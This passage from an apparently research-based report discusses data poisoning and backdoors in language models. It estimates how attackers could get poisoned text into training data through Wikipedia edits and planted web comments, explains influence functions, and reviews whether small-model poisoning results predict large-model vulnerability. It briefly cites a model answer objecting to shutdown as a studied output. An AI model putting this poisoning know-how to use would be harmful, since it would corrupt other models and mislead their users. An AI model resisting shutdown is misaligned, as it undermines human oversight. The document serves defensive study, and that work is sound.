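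In this case, 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures, far more than the 300 that Carlini and Terzis needed to plant a backdoor in a model trained on three million. Their attacker, however, could also choose the captions, while an outsider who controls a web address can change only the picture.

The best-known estimate for text concerns Wikipedia, where malicious edits can enter a published copy before moderators undo them. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate from the same 2023 research that an attacker could modify at least 6.5% of the English edition. They calculate that this would be up to 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an openly documented language model. Those data contained about two trillion tokens, so 0.27% would equal about three million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Even if moderators and filters removed 99.9% of them, about 3,000 would remain.

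Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of some newer collections. In Dolma 3, the data for a later version of OLMo, it accounts for 0.067% of documents. For a simple backdoor, success seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than the poison rate. The smaller share therefore probably offers little protection against such an attack, because adding other text does not reduce the number of Wikipedia articles that an attacker could change.

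Attackers are less sure of getting text into training data through other web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that a comment planted on a randomly chosen page would end up in a training set. About 3.4% of the pages sampled had comments. The text-extraction program kept 71.9% of the comments, and later filters kept 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying these gives 0.13%, so getting 250 comments into the training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. The researchers consider this feasible with automation. Text in online advertisements, by contrast, almost never reached the training data.

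The estimate comes from simulations, because posting real comments could have harmed the sites and their users. It doesn't account for all the protections that websites use against automated posting, and it covers only one way of filtering the data. The simulated comments averaged only 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the number of poisoned tokens matters as well as the number of documents, matching the 420,000 tokens in 250 full-length documents would take about 8,400 successful comments and attempts on more than six million pages.

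Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests, rewriting removed the signal from poison that teaches a model to produce gibberish, which is the behaviour that 250 documents were enough to cause. But about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions remained after rewriting.

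## Whether small models predict how data will influence large ones

The pretraining experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents stop at 13 billion parameters, and the largest comparison of model families in fine-tuning stops at 72 billion. Any claim about bigger models is an extrapolation. Testing one directly would mean pretraining a very large model repeatedly with slightly different data, which would cost too much. Researchers can instead estimate how a change in the data would affect a large model without retraining it, or test the change on a small model and assume that the effect on a large one would be similar.

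### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the method as follows. Training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples. Now add the loss on one further example z, multiplied by a small weight ε. The best parameters shift a little, and the rate at which they shift as ε grows from zero is

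influence on the parameters = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Moving the parameters a small step along the negative of the gradient ∇L(z, θ*) would make the model fit z better. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ*. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the shift small in directions where the loss curves sharply and large in directions where it is nearly flat.

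People usually care about an output f, such as the probability of a certain answer, more than about the parameters. Multiplying by the gradient of f converts one into the other:

influence on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Adding one copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, so the estimated change in f is this influence divided by N.

For example, the steps can be worked through for a delivery firm that uses a one-parameter model, y = θx, to predict the time y in minutes from the distance x in kilometres, with the loss ½(y − θx)². The best fit to its 100 past deliveries is θ* = 3 minutes per kilometre, and the average of x² over those deliveries is 4, so H = 4. A new 2-kilometre delivery then takes 16 minutes instead of the predicted 6.

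- The gradient is −(16 − 6) × 2 = −20.
- The influence on θ is −(1/4) × (−20) = 5.
- With ε = 1/100, the estimated change in θ is 0.05.
- The forecast for a 5-kilometre delivery rises by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 minutes.

Refitting the model with all 101 deliveries changes θ by 0.0495, which is very close to the estimate. If the old deliveries had been shorter, with an average x² of 1, the same new delivery would have had about four times the effect, because the old data would have constrained θ less. A rare signal is effective in the theory of collective action for the same reason.

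The estimate is much less accurate for a large change. If the firm adds 100 copies of the slow delivery, the formula predicts that θ will rise from 3 to 8, as if the original deliveries no longer counted, but refitting gives 5.5.

### Why the estimates are rough for neural networks

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters. A large network usually has many settings that fit the data equally well, and developers stop training before it reaches any of them. As a result, H may have no inverse. H also has an entry for every pair of parameters, which comes to about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters.

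Grosse and colleagues therefore estimated instead how the finished model would change if one adjusted it to fit z better while penalising changes to its parameters and its outputs on the training data. They replaced H with an approximation that always has an inverse and treats the network's layers separately. On a model with 810 million parameters, their estimates correlated with a direct calculation of this adjustment about as well as those from an older, much slower method. They did not compare the estimates with actual retraining, and they expected the method to miss abrupt changes during training, such as the formation of a new mechanism inside the network.

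Later tests have been fairly discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the estimates performed poorly in most settings they tried. They blame the approximations, the uncertain end point of fine-tuning, and changes in parameters that don't necessarily produce matching changes in behaviour. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked estimates for a model with 67 million parameters by training 270 models with different groups of data removed, but notes that the scores don't necessarily predict the size of retraining's effect. Influence scores are therefore better suited to finding candidate passages than to measuring how easily a model can be steered.

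### Which passages influence larger language models

Grosse and colleagues applied the method in 2023 to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They searched at least 10 million passages of training text for those that most raised the probability of a given answer. The passages found for the smallest model often shared only a few words with the answer, while those for the largest tended to share its theme. For an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down, the smallest model's top 20 passages contained matching phrases such as "continue existing", but one of the largest model's top passages came from a novel in which a ship's computer seems lonely.

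The table gives four of their examples and the influence they report for each passage. A value of 1 means that adding one copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7, and a value of 0.1 means it would raise the probability by about 10%.

| The answer | Influential passage, 810 million parameters | Influential passage, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| How economists measure inflation | Economics text that contains the answer (0.122) | Economics text that contains the answer (0.055) |
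| A comic account of a pop star as prime minister | A remark about a band named in the answer (2.570) | Satire about Brexit (0.096) |
| A sum about selling clips | A lawsuit about clips in a lift shaft (0.411) | A calculation of average numbers of friends (0.081) |
| Code for a search algorithm | Text that repeats single letters (0.149) | The same kind of search in another programming language (0.015) |

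In all four examples, the passage's estimated influence was 2 to 27 times larger on the smaller model, which doesn't fit the idea that any given text influences a larger model more. But Grosse and colleagues chose these passages to illustrate a contrast in content, and sometimes skipped higher-ranked ones. The larger model had probably also given the answers a higher probability to begin with, which leaves less room for an increase.

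Influence was spread over many passages. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. No single passage had an influence above 1 on any of the eight answers plotted for the largest model. Ordinary behaviour therefore seems to come from a great many examples, whereas the backdoors in the gibberish experiments came from a few hundred at most.

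English training passages also had more influence on text in other languages in larger models. The researchers translated two of the requests and answers into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages that had most influenced the originals had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. If poisoned text behaves the same way, a test on a small model could miss effects in other languages that would appear in a large one.

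*Under the Influence* (2026), which studied grammar and facts in small models with the GPT-2 architecture, partly supports the trend towards abstract themes. For some grammatical patterns, the most influential sentences included more related structures as scale increased. The paper predicts that simpler patterns will change less. Each estimate came from only one training run, although influence scores are known to vary between runs.

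*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared Pythia models of six sizes. In larger models, the contributions of different kinds of data changed less during training, and some shifts that happened midway through training happened later in smaller models. A small and a large model that have both finished training may therefore be at different stages, which makes it harder to predict data's influence on one from its influence on the other.

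### Whether small and large models react alike

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, compared small and large models directly, using ten very different training sets. Six came from natural sources, such as Wikipedia, books, scientific articles and code documentation. Selection methods produced the other four, including one deliberately made up of the least useful text. They trained models of several sizes on each set, always with a Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and measured each model's loss on six test collections.

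The reference model had 760 million parameters, the largest the budget allowed. The main comparison was with a 57-million-parameter model, which took about 175 times less computing to train. An appendix instead lists the smaller model at 80 million parameters and 85 times less computing, so the difference in computing may have been only about half as large.

R² measures how well the two models agree. It is the share of the variation in the large model's loss across the ten training sets that a linear fit on the small model's loss accounts for. The last column is for an even smaller model, with 37 million parameters.

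| Test collection | R² at 175 times less computing | R² at 370 times less computing |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (how everyday situations continue) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (last words of story passages) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 | not given |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The small model predicted the data's influence on the large one very well for four of the six collections, but poorly for SQuAD. When the gap in model size was wider, the researchers describe agreement as weak for TriviaQA too. On individual test items, agreement was high for most of HellaSwag and much lower for SQuAD. The researchers found no simple rule for predicting which tasks would transfer badly.

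Perhaps the most useful result is that a small model can be informative about a large one even when it can't do the task. On HellaSwag, small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with those of the large model. The loss can fall when the right answer becomes slightly more probable, long before that answer becomes the model's first choice. An experiment on poisoning could likewise measure how much the poison raises the probability of the unwanted behaviour, instead of only counting how often it occurs.

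However, R² does not measure how strongly each model reacts to the data. Suppose three training sets give a small model losses of 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4, and a large model losses of 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2. R² is 1, but the large model's loss changes three times as much. These results therefore show that the data that are better for small models are mostly better for large ones too, but not whether large models are easier to influence. One or two extreme training sets may also have raised R² a lot, since there were only ten sets and they were very different.

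The researchers also tested finer predictions with image classifiers. They scored each training example for its effect on a particular test image, then checked how well the scores predicted a large network's losses after training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, scores computed with a network 1,000 times smaller did almost as well as those from the large network itself, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.21. Both correlations are low, so neither set of scores predicted the losses well.

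A test on CIFAR-10 comes closer to poisoning because it involved chosen examples. For each of four test images, Khaddaj and colleagues removed up to 10% of the training data in several ways, such as removing pictures with a strong estimated effect on that image or up to three quarters of the pictures in its class. R² between a narrow and a wide network was at least 0.97 for all four images. But 10% of this training set is 5,000 pictures, far more than most attacks in this field use, and removing pictures differs from adding false ones.

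In language models, small proxies were less reliable for choosing individual documents. Khaddaj and colleagues used models of 125 to 760 million parameters to select training text for the largest one. Every model's selection beat a random one, but the benefit began to fall once the proxy used only about a quarter of the large model's compute. Average losses, by contrast, still mostly agreed at a 175-fold difference in compute.

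The learning rate can also determine whether a small model predicts how data will influence a large one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which drew on more than 20,000 training runs, found that small models trained with standard learning rates often ranked data sets differently from large ones. When the small models were trained with very small learning rates, the correlation between the rankings was above 0.92 for all three architectures tested. This is another reason to be careful with poisoning experiments that used the same learning rate for every model size.

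### Edits computed on one model and tried on another

Some attackers would have to rely on extrapolation too, because they have access only to a stand-in for the model they want to influence. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attack that makes small edits to existing training examples and adds no new documents. The edits are calculated from influence estimates and should push the trained model towards a chosen output. The edited examples need not show that output.

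The method worked well on a small image classifier. In each of 2,000 experiments, the researchers edited 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to make the network put one picture in a chosen class. The probability of that class rose every time, by 23 percentage points on average, and the share of experiments in which it was the network's top prediction rose from 10% to 37%. Random changes of the same strength had almost no effect. Inserting 100 copies of the target picture with the wrong label generally worked better than the calculated edits, although it is much easier to notice.

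Edits computed on one type of network sometimes worked on another. In 300 experiments with a small residual network and a simple convolutional network, two common designs for image classifiers, transfer was weak on average and depended heavily on the classes involved. In some cases, though, the edits were nearly as effective as on the original network. Transfer was generally stronger from the convolutional network to the residual one than the reverse. Both networks were small, so these experiments do not show whether edits computed on a small model would work on a far larger one.

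The results for language were much weaker. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 stories to make a model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, favour one animal word over another. The chosen word usually became somewhat more likely, but it overtook the original word in only 0.1% of the relevant places on average. In a separate test on simple ciphers, the method mostly strengthened tendencies the model already had and had little effect where the model was confident.

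Rosser and colleagues write that the method weakens with scale, but this doesn't mean larger models resist it, because the language experiments also had far more training data, less accurate influence estimates, and text that can only be changed a whole token at a time. An 8-million-parameter model is also very small by current standards.

Even on images, the experimenters usually retrained only for the last of ten passes through the data. The effect shrank when they retrained for longer, and they see no good evidence that the current attacks would survive full pretraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise notes that the reliable results are limited to images, and that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of actually changing a language model's data.

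Edits that plainly state their point may be more effective than edits chosen by calculating their influence. *Small edits, large models* (2026) reports that 125 real Wikipedia edits by a small group of volunteers measurably changed how language models responded on the edited topics. The volunteers weren't attackers, and they didn't need to estimate the edits' influence because they openly wrote what they wanted readers to know.

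### Which findings carry over to poisoning

Khaddaj and colleagues' results are most relevant to poison that resembles an ordinary change in the data, such as a large amount of slanted text about a company. Such poison is likely to shift small and large models in the same direction. In the experiments on preferences for companies, smaller and larger models responded similarly at the end of pretraining but not after clean fine-tuning, so similar effects before fine-tuning don't guarantee similar effects afterward.

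Agreement on average loss is almost irrelevant to backdoors. The 250 documents that taught every model to produce gibberish would make up less than 0.003% of the 15.3 billion tokens on which Khaddaj and colleagues trained their largest model. The test collections would not contain the trigger, so models with and without the backdoor could have nearly the same loss on each one.

Influence functions have a related weakness with groups of similar examples. If a model learns the same rule from 250 poisoned documents, removing one hardly matters because 249 remain. Each document could therefore have an estimated influence near zero, even though together they cause the backdoor. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* acknowledges that the method may overlook this redundancy. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues found that even the approximation used by Grosse and colleagues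 could not reliably trace a poisoned test case back to the poisoned training data.

A small model may also fail to learn a behaviour that a large one learns easily. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, testing only the smallest agent would have greatly understated how vulnerable the largest was. Measuring probabilities instead of completed actions might have revealed the trend at smaller sizes, as with the HellaSwag results, but nobody seems to have tested this for poisoning.

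The trend towards abstract themes suggests that tests on small models could also give false reassurance about poison that never states its message. Such poison might influence a large model through its theme and leave a small one unaffected. The fine-tuning experiments with indirect poison are compatible with this, because the largest models reacted most, but every training example in those experiments was poisoned.

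### How far current models exceed the tests

Companies that sell access to closed models have generally kept their parameter counts secret, so outsiders cannot know exactly how much larger the models in use in late 2026 are than those in the experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein had to rely on an outside estimate for GPT-4o. Developers of open models disclose more, and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, is the largest model of disclosed size in any of the fine-tuning studies. The table therefore uses a hypothetical one-trillion-parameter model for comparison.

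| Experiment | Largest model tested | How many times larger the hypothetical model is |
|---|---|---|
| Edits calculated from influence estimates (Rosser and colleagues) | 8 million (language) | 125,000 |
| Agreement between small and large models (Khaddaj and colleagues) | 760 million | 1,300 |
| Fixed number of documents in pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 13 billion | 77 |
| Influence functions (Grosse and colleagues) | 52 billion | 19 |
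| Fine-tuning with small amounts of poison (Bowen and colleagues) | 72 billion | 14 |
| Fine-tuning on entirely poisoned data (Schreiber and Goldstein) | 671 billion | 1.5 |

The gap in compute is even wider. Chinchilla-optimal training data grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows with roughly the square of model size, or about 5,900-fold from 13 billion parameters to one trillion. Khaddaj and colleagues found poor agreement between small and large models on some tasks when compute differed by a factor of 370, but their smallest models could barely do those tasks. Two more capable models might agree across a wider gap.

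Parameter counts are also an imperfect way to compare models. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so it differs in design as well as size from the 13-billion-parameter model in the pretraining experiments.

Researchers need to extrapolate from small models much more for pretraining than for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes far less computing, and some companies offer it as a service for their closed models, so outside researchers can test small amounts of poisoned data directly on some very large models. To study poisoned pretraining data, they have to rely on smaller models unless a developer runs the test.
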